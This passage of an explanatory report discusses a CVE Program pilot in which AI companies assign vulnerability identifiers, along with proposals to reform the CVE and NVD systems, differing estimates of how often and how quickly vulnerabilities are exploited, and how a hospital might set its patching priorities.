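The CVE Program is also running a six-month test of whether AI companies should assign identifiers for vulnerabilities they find in other people's software. *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires participating companies to provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, and identify the product by its repository or download. They may not assign an identifier if the supplier is a CNA. If it isn't, they must contact the supplier, and can publish after 72 hours if no other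 CNA has assigned one. They shouldn't assign identifiers to faults that matter only in unsupported or unrealistic installations.

These rules would have excluded the SQLite fakes, but the fakes came through MITRE's public form, which the pilot doesn't change. A company in the pilot also judges its own discoveries. 72 hours is very little time for a volunteer project to check a report, particularly if ten arrive together. The requirement to give each record a complete CWE type may be harder to meet than it looks. Research presented at the July forum found that language models are better at detecting vulnerable code than at choosing the precise type of weakness, so the human reviewers will have to do more than approve the model's answer.

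The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes a larger change, which is to separate the naming of vulnerabilities from the other services built on those names and create a global catalogue with more open governance and funding from several countries. The United States has always been the CVE Program's only funder. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek again argued for structural changes to the whole system in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, their response to NIST's August request for ideas on modernising the NVD. More funders would make a sudden shutdown less likely, but the records would become more accurate only if some of the money paid for people to check them.

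### How many recorded vulnerabilities do attackers exploit?

The usual estimate is that about 1% of published vulnerabilities across all software are exploited. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that VulnCheck counted 422 exploited vulnerabilities among more than 40,000 published in 2025. VulnCheck gives a share of about 1.4% for 2026 and calls this stable, but 1.4% of the 2025 total would be about 670, not 422, so the two figures probably measure different things. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) describes the 1,363 vulnerabilities behind the 1.4% figure as additions to VulnCheck's catalogue in 2026, and some of these may have CVE records from earlier years.

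CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities is much smaller than the CVE list. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), a small outlet's own count, found 324 additions by 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025. That is a 45% increase, while the number of CVE records more than doubled. In late July, Business Standard had reported no rise in additions, which sceptics took as evidence against the more alarming predictions, but that report is now out of date.

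Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit published vulnerabilities differ even more. VulnCheck says that the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Recorded Future, another security company, says that the average fell from three days to one. Both agree that attackers are getting faster, but a hospital can't plan around estimates whose latest figures differ by a factor of 80. The trend can also look steeper than it is, because the data don't yet include recent vulnerabilities that attackers will take longer to exploit.

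There doesn't seem to be a published figure for how many vulnerabilities in AI products have been exploited. Maugeri's study found roughly 2,000 AI-related records up to 2025, and if 1% of them were exploited, that would be about 20. This is only a guess, since nobody has shown that attackers treat machine learning libraries like other software. Comparing the AI-related records with catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities could give a better number, but it would still be a minimum, because CISA's catalogue accepts only vulnerabilities with a CVE identifier and attacks on a model's inputs are hard to recognise.

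The hospital can still decide what to fix first without knowing the overall rate. Cornelißen explains that a CISA directive of June 2026, which binds only US federal agencies, uses four criteria: whether the system can be reached from the internet, whether the vulnerability is in the catalogue of exploited ones, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attacker would gain partial or full control. In the worst case, an agency must fix the vulnerability within three days and check whether an intruder has already got in. For the image server with the upload bug, the hospital knows from its own network whether the server can be reached from the internet, however poor the public record is.
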